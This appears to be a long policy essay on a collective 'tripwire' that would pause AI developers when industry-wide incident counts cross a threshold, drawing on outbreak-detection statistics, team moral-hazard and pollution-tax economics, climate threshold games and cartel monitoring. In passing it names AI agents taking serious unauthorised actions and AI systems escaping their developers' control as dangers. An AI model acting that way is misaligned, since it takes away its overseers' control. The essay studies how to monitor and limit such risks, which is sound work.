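Many European countries use a method that finds the quiet weeks without laboratory tests. *Influenza surveillance in Europe* (Vega, Lozano and colleagues, 2012) describes how it separates each past winter into an epidemic and the weeks around it. Analysts find the week with the most cases, then the two consecutive weeks with the most, then the three with the most, and so on, calculating each period's share of the season's cases. They stop when one more week would add less than a set share of the season's cases, between 2% and 4% depending on the country, and count the period they have reached as the epidemic.

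They then take the highest weekly rates from before each epidemic, about 30 in all, which would be three from each of ten seasons. The alarm level is

threshold = average + 1.645 × standard deviation

About 5% of values from a normal distribution would exceed this level. The multiplier is smaller than CDC's, but the average is higher because it includes only the busiest weeks before each epidemic.

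Vega and colleagues tested the method on data from 19 countries. For each season, they calculated the threshold from the other seasons and compared it with that season's rates. The rate was above the threshold in 71.8% of epidemic weeks and below it in 95.5% of the other weeks. In a 33-week season with a ten-week epidemic, that is about one false alarm. The first alert typically came within a week of the start of the epidemic. Vega and colleagues consider avoiding false alarms more important than catching every epidemic week, because announcing an epidemic attracts media attention and sets off measures such as vaccination campaigns. The case for avoiding false alarms is stronger if an alarm halts the release of new AI models.

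The weakness of these figures is that nobody had an independent record of when each epidemic began. The same method defined the epidemics and set the thresholds for detecting them. In the 2009–10 pandemic season, it counted 13 weeks of alerts in Norway and 11 in Israel as false. Both countries had two waves of illness that season, but the method allows only one epidemic per season, so it classified the first wave as a quiet period, and the alerts were arguably correct. AI developers would have the same difficulty, because they cannot estimate a false-alarm rate until they agree on what counts as a real rise in risk.

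### Farrington's algorithm and cumulative sums

Unlike flu, which arrives every winter, many infections can flare up at any time, as AI incidents can. *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease* (Farrington, Andrews and colleagues, 1996) introduced a method for screening large numbers of weekly infection reports. England's health agency used it for more than twenty years, according to *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016).

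The method compares the current count with counts from the same time of year in earlier years. Analysts fit a trend to the old counts, giving less weight to past outbreaks so that these don't raise the estimate of what is normal. The trend gives an expected count μ for the current week or month. The alarm level, in a simplified version, is

limit = μ + z × √(φμ + V)

Here φ measures how much more the counts vary than they would if cases were independent, V is the uncertainty in the estimate of μ, and z sets the false-alarm rate, which is 0.135% when z is 3.

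*Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2017) applies this method to cases of meningococcal disease in Germany in January 2008. Twenty-one monthly counts from the previous three years gave a limit of 21.1. The actual count was 13, so there was no alarm. Two more refined versions of the calculation gave limits of 24 and 24.5.

A simpler rule would set the limit at three standard deviations above the average for the seven months around the previous January. The average was 7.1 and the limit 15.0. Allévius and Höhle calculate that this rule would cause false alarms 0.68% of the time, five times the intended rate. If the counts had been a quarter as large, the false alarm rate would have been 9.5%. Small counts do not follow a bell curve, because they cannot fall below zero but can occasionally jump. Serious AI incidents will hopefully be rare enough for this to matter, so companies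 should calculate limits from a distribution meant for counts.

Both rules judge each period by itself, so they can miss a rise that is small but persistent. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

In each period, analysts add the new count to the running sum and subtract an allowance somewhat above the normal count. If the result is negative, they reset it to zero. Suppose that AI companies together normally have 10 incidents a month, the allowance is 12, and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 8. Monthly counts of 14, 15, 13 and 16 give sums of 2, 5, 6 and 10. The alarm sounds in the fourth month, although none of the four counts is remarkable alone.

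### How well the algorithms perform

*Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) compared 21 algorithms on simulated weekly data with inserted outbreaks of different sizes. The researchers knew exactly when each outbreak began, which avoids the problem in the European flu study. The table gives five of the results.

| Algorithm | Outbreak-free weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week | Alarms that fell in an outbreak |
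|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| Average of last seven weeks plus a margin (EARS C1) | 6.9% | 66.3% | 57.4% | 21.2% |
| Bayes 3 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 71.9% | 23.6% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% | 70.5% | 9.5% |

None of the 21 algorithms combined few false alarms with high sensitivity. The improved Farrington algorithm would give a false alarm about once every two years but missed more than half of the outbreaks. CUSUM caught four in five outbreaks but would give false alarms in 23 weeks of an ordinary year. Bédubourg and Le Strat ran the algorithms with recommended or default settings. A higher alarm level would have given CUSUM fewer false alarms but made it somewhat less sensitive.

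The values in the last column are low partly because only 6.2% of the simulated weeks were part of an outbreak. Even a small false-alarm rate in the other weeks therefore produced many of the alarms, and false alarms make up a larger share when the event is rarer.

*Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* found the same trade-off in real data from northwestern Ethiopia, using 200 settings of the improved Farrington algorithm. At most 26% of alarms were true for the settings that caught every malaria event, and the settings with no false alarms caught at most 40% of events. One compromise caught 73% of events with 74% true alarms, but only 37% of events were caught in time. The researchers preferred a setting that caught 53% in time, although about half of its alarms were false.

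The length of the counting period also affects how quickly a rise is detected. In *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, an algorithm built for daily counts typically detected outbreaks two to three days before algorithms that smoothed the data with moving totals. The smoothing algorithms gave more consistent alarms after the first detection. Similarly, a quarterly AI incident count would be steadier than a monthly one, but a sudden rise could go unnoticed for up to three months.

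### Pooled and separate alarms for five AI companies

A collective tripwire also requires choosing whether to set the alarm on the industry total or on each company's count. Suppose five companies each average two incidents a month and incidents are independent. Each company's monthly count then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent events in a fixed period. The industry total also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of 10.

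The table compares four rules. For the rules that use only separate alarms, the last column gives the chance that the affected company's own alarm sounds.

| Alarm sounds when | False alarms a month | Chance of catching a doubling at all five | Chance of catching a rise from 2 to 10 at one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reaches 18 | 1.4% | 70% | 53% |
| Any company reaches 6 | 8.0% | 70% | 93% |
| Any company reaches 7 | 2.2% | 44% | 87% |
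| Total reaches 18 or any company reaches 8 | At most 2.0% | At least 70% | At least 78% |

The pooled alarm and the separate alarms set at six are equally good at detecting a general doubling within a month. But the separate alarms would give a false alarm about once a year, compared with about once every six years for the pooled alarm. Raising the separate alarms to seven removes most of the false alarms, but then they miss more than half of the doublings.

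Pooling makes an industry-wide rise easier to detect because random variation partly cancels out when companies add their counts. The total is five times as large as one company's count, but its standard deviation is only about 2.2 times as large (the square root of five). If incidents double at every company, the total rises by 3.2 standard deviations, while each company's count rises by only 1.4. A rise at just one company is easier to detect in that company's own count, where eight extra incidents amount to 5.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 in the total. Allévius and Höhle warn of the same effect in disease data, where noise from other regions can hide a large rise in a small region.

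The last row combines the pooled alarm with the separate ones. Because the pooled alarm detects general rises, the separate alarms can have thresholds high enough that they very rarely sound by mistake.

Even the pooled alarm has limited power. If the combined rate rises by half, to 15 a month, the alarm has only a 25% chance of catching it in any given month, so detection takes four months on average. An alarm also leaves a good deal of doubt. Suppose that the rates have really doubled in one month out of a hundred. Then the chance that an alarm is real is

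0.70 × 0.01 / (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.014 × 0.99) ≈ 33%

An automatic pause would be worthwhile only if the harm it prevents when the alarm is real is more than twice the loss from an unnecessary pause. That could easily be true for a severe danger. For a mild one, an alarm should probably lead to an investigation first, as usually happens in public health. Bédubourg and Le Strat note that an epidemiologist has to confirm each statistical alarm, and the World Health Organization declares international emergencies by judgement rather than by formula.

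All these figures assume that incidents are independent. If every fault caused two incidents instead of one, and the average total stayed at 10, the pooled alarm's false-alarm rate would rise from 1.4% to 6.8% a month. Farrington's φ corrects for this clustering, but analysts need a long record to estimate φ.

A middle option between pooled and separate alarms is to fit one model to all sites and use it to set a limit for each. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) extends Farrington's algorithm in this way and applies it to sick leave at French companies. Each company's limit reflects its own normal level but draws on past data from all the companies. In simulations with 50 companies, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 2.5% per company each week. In one scenario, the ordinary algorithm applied to each company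 separately gave about 17%. Both methods detected roughly half of medium-sized outbreaks.

A rule that stopped every company whenever any one company's alarm sounded would still be unworkable with 50 companies. If each company independently had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm each week, there would be at least one false alarm in 72% of weeks. With five companies, the figure would be 12%, but they would have far less shared history to draw on.

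### Google Flu Trends

An alarm level also stops working if the indicator's relationship to the danger changes. In November 2008, Google began estimating flu activity from searches on its site. Its engineers had compared the 50 million most common searches with CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates were available about a day after each week ended, while CDC's reports took one to two weeks.

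Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of a flu pandemic in spring 2009, registering only 3% of the extra illness that doctors reported nationally. Google rebuilt the model that autumn, and the new version reproduced 94% of the same wave. This was a weak test because the engineers had used data from that wave to build the new version.

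The new version then erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high. In the winter of 2012–13, it put the peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, when CDC's figure was 6.1%. Both that winter and the one before, its estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before CDC's figures did, so a duty to act based on them would have started too early.

The two versions accounted for 91% and 94% of the variation in CDC's national figures in the data Google used to build them, but only 64% and 73% in live use. Olson and colleagues suggest that people's search habits had changed, and that later epidemics differed in their timing and in the ages of the people affected. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) attributes more of the decline to Google's own changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, which could lead healthy people to search for flu remedies. According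 to *Social media*, a review of new tools for outbreak surveillance, Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

AI indicators can drift in similar ways. If companies train their models more on benchmark-like tasks, a capability index may rise faster than general ability. A better automated monitor can also raise an incident count even when incidents are no more frequent. Researchers noticed the errors in Google's flu estimates because CDC was still collecting reports from doctors. A collective tripwire would need a similar check on whether its automated count still measures the same thing. For example, people could review a random sample of agent activity by hand every quarter.

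### How AI differs from flu

The disease-surveillance methods need more past data than AI has. Vega and colleagues required at least five seasons of data from each country. Epoch AI's current trend in capabilities covers only two full years, and no industry-wide incident count exists yet. Analysts must also decide which parts of a short record are normal. In *Applying the moving epidemic method to determine influenza epidemic and intensity thresholds*, a study from Tunisia, the method worked better without the pandemic season. If AI companies began counting now, they would have to decide whether to include months like the one with the Hugging Face attack. Including such a month would raise the limit, possibly by a lot when the record is short.

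AI also has no equivalent of flu's off-season. CDC can measure the background level in summer because laboratory tests confirm that there is little flu then. No test can show that AI risk was low in a given month, so a baseline made from recent incident counts describes only what is usual, which may already be unsafe.

Growth makes this worse. If incidents doubled in a year as AI spread, the normal total in the example would rise from 10 to 20 a month, and the fixed alarm at 18 would sound in 70% of months. Farrington's algorithm would avoid this by including the trend in the expected count, so its limit would rise too. But incidents could then double every year without causing an alarm, because disease algorithms detect departures from the expected pattern. If a tripwire is meant to cap total harm, the companies have to base the limit on how much harm is acceptable. They can use these methods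 only to calculate how often chance would push the count over that limit.

Definitions change even in flu surveillance. Until 2021, CDC left out patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than flu. It now counts them, which probably explains part of the rise in its baseline from 2.2% in 2018 (*Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States*) to 3.1%. Fever and cough stay the same from year to year, but what counts as a serious unauthorised action by an AI agent will change as agents gain new abilities and permissions. After each change, the companies would have to recalculate old counts or start a new baseline.

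Finally, a baseline is useful only if smaller harms come before the large one. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon might cause no incidents until the attack. Public health agencies act on a single case if it is dangerous enough, without waiting for a statistical excess. Allévius and Höhle point out that a single case of Ebola is a serious threat, whereas only larger clusters of the common gut infection *Campylobacter* lead to action. In the US, every human infection with a new type of influenza A has been notifiable since 2007. The equivalent for the gravest AI incidents would be a threshold of one incident anywhere in the industry.

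## Free riding before and after the trigger

Choosing a sound alarm level does not give companies a reason to respect it. A company that slows down pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals. Suppose that slowing down for a few months costs any of the five developers $30 million and spares the industry $100 million in expected harm, such as lawsuits and attacks on the companies' systems. The five share that benefit equally, so the company that slows down gets only $20 million of it. The table shows the result for company A.

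| Other companies that slow down | A's result if it slows down | A's result if it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 |

Whatever the others do, A is better off by 10 if it carries on. The other four face the same choice, so nobody slows down and everyone ends up with 0, although each could have had 70. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI companies in July 2026. Harm to the public would strengthen the case for slowing down, but a company that considers only its own interests ignores that harm.

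The outcome depends on how much of the benefit the company keeps. If there were only three companies, each would gain 33 from its own restraint and lose 30, so restraint would be worthwhile. A company may also slow down alone when it would suffer most of the harm itself. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. No single company has such a strong reason to slow down when the industry's total rises slowly.

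### What a shared trigger changes

A promise to slow down after a crossing doesn't change the numbers in the table. A still gains 10 by carrying on then, so the agreement has to penalize that choice. A loses 30 by slowing down but avoids 20 in harm, so the penalty only has to exceed 10.

The companies could also agree that if one breaks the pause, all of them resume. A would then have to choose between 70 and 0, so it would keep the pause. But this works only if the others notice a breach, and a mistaken suspicion would also end the pause. Cartels whose members see only the market price have the same problem.

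A trigger can also spare companies from having to go first. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for individual researchers. Each would stop working on AI capabilities for an agreed number of months, but only if enough colleagues at every frontier company signed too. A website would keep the names secret until enough had signed. Such a pledge removes the risk of slowing down alone and ending up with −10, but not the temptation to take 80 instead of 70 once the others have stopped.

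Free riding also happens before the industry crosses the threshold. Suppose company A could spend 12 on safeguards that would lower the chance of crossing it this quarter by 20 percentage points. If crossing triggers a pause that costs each of the five companies 30, the safeguards save A 6 on average and save the five companies 30 in total. A will not spend 12 to save 6, and if the others reason the same way, the industry will cross the threshold more often than any of them would like.

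Companies may also rush to release models when they can see a crossing coming. Suppose the incident count stands at 36 out of 40 with a month left in the quarter, and A's next model needs six more weeks of training. A could pay 5 for extra computing power, finish in three weeks and release the model before a pause that would cost it 30. If all five companies hurry, they will probably test less and have more incidents, so the crossing will come sooner. By then, they will have released the models that the pause should have held back. Fishing fleets that share a quota race in much the same way.

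The agreement could remove the reward for hurrying by covering models that companies finished in, say, the ninety days before the crossing. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied a similar question for polluters who clean up voluntarily under the threat of a tax on the whole group if they miss a goal. Whether this scheme reliably leads to the cheapest clean-up depends partly on whether the tax can apply retroactively. A retroactive pause would be harder to carry out than a retroactive tax, because a company cannot easily withdraw a model that customers already use, or withdraw one at all once they have downloaded it.

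### Why a team cannot discipline itself

The economics of teamwork explains why A would not pay for the safeguards. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) showed that when anyone can see a group's total output but nobody can see how much each member contributed, no way of dividing all of that output among the members will make them all work as hard as they should.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof. Member *i* chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs that member vᵢ(aᵢ). The team earns x, and member *i* receives a share sᵢ(x). The best outcome for the team as a whole requires each member to keep working until a little more effort costs as much as it earns:

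∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

But member *i* cares about personal pay, and stops when

sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every member *i*, which means that each member receives the whole of each extra dollar. A team of five would have to pay out five dollars for each extra dollar it produces, but it has only that one dollar to divide.

Border points out that this short argument covers only pay that changes smoothly with earnings. A team might instead cut pay sharply if earnings fall below a target, but the full proof rules this out too. Suppose a team of five earns $10 less than it should. Any of the five could be responsible, and near the best outcome, a shirker who costs the team $10 saves about $10 worth of effort. To deter all five, the team must cut everyone's pay by about $10, or $50 in total. Only $10 is missing, so the members would have to get rid of the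 other $40, which they can't do while sharing all the earnings among themselves.

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who keeps what the members lose. For example, suppose a full effort by all five members costs each of them 12 and earns the team 100. The outsider pays each member 18 if the team earns at least 100, and nothing otherwise. A member who shirks saves at most 12 and loses 18. In a normal year, the members receive 90 in total and the outsider keeps 10.

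A pause after a threshold is crossed resembles this solution because all five developers lose time and sales, and none receives what the others lose. A fine on each developer would not have the same effect if the money went into a fund that the developers then shared equally, because each would get its money back.

However, the members have a shared interest in cancelling the punishment afterwards. If all five developers believe a crossing was a false alarm, each gains if they agree to ignore it, so someone other than the companies has to be able to insist on the pause. Under a target, developer A also has no reason to put effort into its own safeguards if it expects developer B to cause a crossing anyway. A group in which nobody makes an effort can therefore be as stable as one in which everybody does.

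*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work if members dislike risk. It described an alternative, called a "massacre" contract, that punishes all members but one after a poor result. This would be a bad response rule for AI because one developer would continue at full speed after a warning about the whole industry.

### Segerson's tax on total pollution

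Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control*, applied this reasoning to pollution that reaches a river from many farms. A regulator can measure the pollution in the river but cannot tell how much came from each farm. Segerson (1985) had set out the scheme in a working paper with the same title. Every polluter *i* pays

Tᵢ(x) = tᵢ × (x − x̄) + kᵢ if x is above x̄

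Tᵢ(x) = tᵢ × (x − x̄) if x is at or below x̄

Here x is the total measured pollution, x̄ is the target, tᵢ is a tax rate and kᵢ is a fixed penalty for missing the target. If pollution is below the target, the payment is negative, so the polluter receives money.

The tax works because each polluter pays for the entire excess, not just a share. Suppose each tonne of pollution causes damage worth 10, and one of five farms could prevent a tonne at a cost of 6. If the farms split the cost of the damage, that farm pays only 2 for the tonne, so it lets the tonne into the river. Under Segerson's tax, at a rate of 10, the farm pays 10, so preventing the tonne is cheaper. The regulator collects 50 from the five farms for damage of 10, so the group loses more than the shortfall, as in Holmstrom's solution.

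The fixed penalty can also do the job without the tax. Its size has to be

kᵢ = Cᵢ′(aᵢ) / (∂F/∂aᵢ)

where Cᵢ′(aᵢ) is the cost of cutting pollution a little further and F is the probability that the total stays below the target. The cost of a further cut is thus divided by the improvement in the group's chances.

A collective tripwire has the same form, with the pause as the fixed penalty. In the earlier example, safeguards that cost A 12 would lower the chance of a crossing by 20 percentage points, so they would be worthwhile for A only if the pause cost it at least 12 / 0.2, or 60. A pause that costs 30 is half as severe as it needs to be. The companies could make the pause longer, but then false alarms would also cost more. For a small developer whose safeguards cost 12 but lower the chance by only 2 points, the pause would have to cost 600.

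Segerson lets the tax rate and the penalty vary between polluters to deal with such differences. To set them correctly, the regulator must know what it costs each polluter to cut pollution, how much damage the pollution does and how each polluter affects the total. A regulator that knew this much about AI developers might do better to regulate each one directly.

An advantage of a group penalty is that it gives factories a reason to keep cutting emissions after the total falls below the target, whereas a factory with its own limit has no reason to go below it. Chance events such as heavy rain can push the total over the target, so every further cut makes the penalty a little less likely. A shared threshold on AI incidents would create the same incentive if the incident count were noisy.

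### Laboratory tests, collusion and blameless companies

Experiments with groups of players support the theory fairly well. In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008) tested two taxes on total pollution. When the players could not communicate, both taxes brought emissions close to the best level for society. Moving the point at which the tax began did not change average emissions, but it made individual decisions less efficient.

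In *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*, Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer replaced the tax with a loss of subsidies. Players acting as farmers began to lose their subsidies when total pollution passed a target. This worked as well as a tax and brought pollution close to the best level. However, players could not lose more than the subsidy, so once it was gone, more pollution cost them nothing.

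A tripwire with a fixed-length pause has the same gap. Once the companies know they will cross the threshold, further incidents in that quarter don't lengthen the pause. They could combine both parts of Segerson's formula, with a pause of 60 days for any crossing and two more days for each incident above 40.

Palm-Forster and colleagues acknowledge that policies of this type are rare outside the laboratory. One reason is that they punish blameless firms. A farm that has invested heavily in cleaner methods can still be penalised because its neighbours have not, or because the weather was bad. In the opening example, company B, with only four incidents, would have to stop for sixty days, just like company C, with twelve.

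Palm-Forster and colleagues tested an exemption that let players keep their subsidies, however polluted the river became, if they bought a conservation technology that the regulator could verify. More players bought it, but total pollution stayed about the same and the policy cost more, because some players could have cut pollution more cheaply in other ways. Exempting AI developers with approved safeguards would strongly encourage companies to adopt them, but it would have the further drawback that if most companies qualified, crossing the threshold would stop hardly any of them.

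Collusion is another problem. If the five farms act as one, an extra tonne costs them 50 in total, so they will spend up to 50 to avoid a tonne that does 10 of damage. The regulator could divide the tax rate by five, but that rate would be far too low for farms that don't cooperate. Millock and Salanié conclude in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate* that such taxes are "severely constrained" when the regulator does not know how much polluters cooperate. They recommend a low tax on total pollution for groups that cooperate, and costly monitoring of individual polluters for groups that do not.

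AI developers certainly communicate, but this is more likely to lead them to underreport incidents together than to be excessively cautious. Farmers cannot change the regulator's measurements of the river, whereas AI companies would supply most of the incident figures themselves and could find underreporting cheaper than prevention.

### Certain and uncertain thresholds

Thresholds can make cooperation easier, because each member's contribution may decide whether the group succeeds. Segerson (2022) concludes in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* that interactions within the group matter especially in such cases, because members have to coordinate. Researchers have studied this mainly through games about dangerous climate change.

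Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran one of the first such experiments. They gave each student in a group of six €40 and asked them to put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, the students kept the rest of their money. Otherwise, they all lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

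A fair share of the target was €20, which left each student with €20 if the group succeeded. A student in a group that paid nothing would keep an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. It therefore made sense for a group to pay nothing at a 10% risk. At a 90% risk, half of the groups failed even though success would have left each student with about five times as much money as paying nothing.

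In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) varied what players knew about the threshold. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying any, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

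With a known threshold of 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two failures, one student contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, groups proposed an average of 166, more than the groups with a known threshold had proposed. They contributed an average of only 77, and none avoided the loss.

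The difference comes from the value of one more chip. If students know the threshold is 150 and the group has 149 chips, buying one more costs a student €1 but saves that student €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays each student. The ten students together gain €2 from the chip, but no student will pay €1 to gain €0.20, so the uncertain threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

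The same reasoning predicts how much vagueness cooperation can survive. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, full cooperation is stable only if

width of the range ≤ loss / (cost of a chip − its payment to the buyer)

With their numbers, the limit is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or 15.8 chips. They compared five ranges, all centred on 150.

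| Threshold | Groups out of ten certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down about where the formula predicts. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of doing so.

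Groups can fail to meet even a known threshold if it demands too much. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a game in groups of five. All groups succeeded when the target required half of their money, but only 64% did when it required three-quarters. When the higher target was uncertain, between 100 and 200 tokens, 28% of groups reached the midpoint of 150.

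In two other versions, groups began with an expected target of 100 tokens and learned halfway through that it was close to 150. They raised their contributions sharply, but only 36% of groups reached 150 even when the warning was precise to within five tokens. Pledges made after the warning predicted contributions much better than the original pledges did. If AI developers learned that a danger was nearer than they had thought, they should probably make new commitments rather than rely on the old ones.

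Nobody knows the exact level at which AI becomes catastrophic, so fear of that level alone is unlikely to hold developers back. An agreed limit can be exact, which is a good reason to settle on a number such as 40 incidents, even if 38 or 43 would be equally defensible. But in the experiments, the loss followed automatically when a group fell short. An agreed limit will have a similar effect only if companies expect the pause to follow just as surely once the limit is reached.

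Random variation in an indicator makes even an exact limit work like a vague one. The earlier alarm, set at 18 incidents a month, sounds in 70% of months when the industry averages 20. If A prevents an average of one incident a month, the chance falls to 62%. A pause costs A 30, so this 8-point drop saves A an average of 2.4 a month. If the count did not vary by chance and stood at exactly 18, preventing one incident would save A 30.

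These games leave out much of what matters in the AI industry. The players had similar resources and small sums at stake, and none of them was trying to overtake the others. Hurlstone and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to climate policy, and the same caution applies to AI. The calculation about the last chip applies more widely, because it depends only on how much one member's effort changes the chance of a shared loss.

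### Marginal-risk clauses

Some company policies already depend on what rivals do, but in a way that can weaken safeguards. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI considers "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already make possible. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind takes the related position that its framework protects society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

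The reasoning is sound for one company at a time. Suppose five models' safeguards each block 95% of misuse attempts, and then E releases an equally capable model that blocks only 80%. Criminals will switch to E's model, so A adds little danger if it also drops to 80%. But once all five have dropped to 80%, E can no longer undo the damage by restoring its own safeguards. If another company then drops to 60%, the others can make the same argument.

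Such a clause does not, in principle, excuse the company that moves first, but companies may disagree about which one did. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, and that when one company adopts weaker triggers, the others come under pressure to match it.

The marginal-risk argument also depends on the type of risk. It fits misuse, where a second capable model adds little to the risk created by the first. But when the danger is an AI system escaping its developer's control, each company that runs such systems adds a risk of its own, whatever its rivals do. A company that applied the argument to this danger would underestimate how much risk it adds.

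A tripwire based on total harm would register the combined effect of all these steps. The companies could still undermine it by adding a clause that frees each of them whenever a rival fails to comply. The clause resembles the threat that everyone will resume if one company breaks the pause, and that threat can hold an agreement together. For the threat to deter anyone, an outside body should have to confirm the breach, because a company that judges for itself could easily use the clause as an excuse to resume.

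### Developers outside the agreement

A pause can benefit the developers who join it even if others stay out. In the table at the start of this section, if A, B, C and D slow down and E does not, each of the four gets 50, compared with 0 if nobody slows down, and E gets 80. But the table assumes that E's progress does not hurt the others. If E used the time to take their customers, and each of the four lost more than 50 as a result, they would be better off without the agreement.

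Amodei raised this objection about Chinese projects, and Axios reports that US companies and policymakers share the concern. Chinese developers also release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no company or government can switch them off everywhere. American companies would have a similar problem if one of them refused to join. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* estimated that Meta and xAI were two to five months behind the leader, and argued that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part.

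The companies must also decide whether outsiders' models count towards the indicator. If those models count, a Chinese model could set off a pause that binds only American companies, and an outsider could cause one deliberately. If they don't count, the indicator will miss some of the danger. One compromise would be to count outsiders' models but respond to them with stronger safeguards instead of a pause.

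The AI Futures Project argues that the US can slow down alone for a while without losing its lead. In July 2026, it put the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months. But it estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the US and train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, so they would have less to copy if American models stopped improving.

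The group also argues that slowing down might give the US a larger lead when it mattered most, if American companies used the time to improve their security. These companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after a US company built one. China might also choose to regulate its own developers, and if it did not, the US could speed up again before it lost its lead.

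The argument about copying is plausible, but it weakens as Chinese developers improve their own research and depend less on American models. The one-year estimate is also only a judgement. If China needed just three months to catch up, a complete sixty-day halt would use up two-thirds of the lead. Holding back releases while development continued would use up less of it and give Chinese companies less to distil.

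The AI Futures Project suggests that the US could relax its risk limit if China accelerated, and match any restraint China showed. This is a marginal-risk clause for countries, and the option to speed up again could weaken American safeguards just when the danger was growing. The group accepts that a unilateral US slowdown would gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

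Trade measures could make staying out of an agreement less attractive. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. If a country loses more from these restrictions than it gains from free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects others to. Until an AI agreement has similar measures, its members can pause for only a limited total time, and every false alarm will use up some of it.

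## Spotting a cheat from totals: evidence from cartels

Developers who agree to hold back also need to know whether the others are doing so. Cartels have long faced this problem. Their members are competitors who agree to keep prices high, usually by each selling less than they could. Any member can gain by secretly cutting its price and selling more, and the others often see only market-wide figures such as the price or total sales. Cartels harm the public, but their history shows how much a group can learn about one member from such figures.

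### Stigler on secret price cuts

Cheating is hard to tell from bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game played with a die that may be unfair. If a player expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds but loses 20, the die may still be fair, because a fair die would produce at least 20 losses about 8% of the time. That probability falls to about 2% for 40 losses in 100 rounds and practically zero for 400 in 1,000, so the player eventually becomes certain that the die is unfair, but loses money in the meantime.

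In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) asked how a cartel could detect secret price cuts. His preferred method was to fix each member's market share and inspect its output, because a firm that cannot sell more gains nothing from a lower price. But inspection leaves records that can expose an illegal cartel. Without inspection, members have to watch where customers go and suspect any firm that wins too many, since a secret discount is worthwhile only if it attracts business.

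Stigler calculated how much a cheat could gain before the others noticed. In one example, ten firms share 100 customers, each of whom normally has a 90% chance of buying from the same firm again. The cheat can take enough customers from one rival to raise its own sales by 5.4% before that rival becomes suspicious. If it does the same to all nine rivals, its sales rise by about 50%. If the nine combine their information, the most it can gain unnoticed falls to about 29%, which still leaves plenty of room to cheat. Stigler also warned that one of the firms sharing information might be the cheat.

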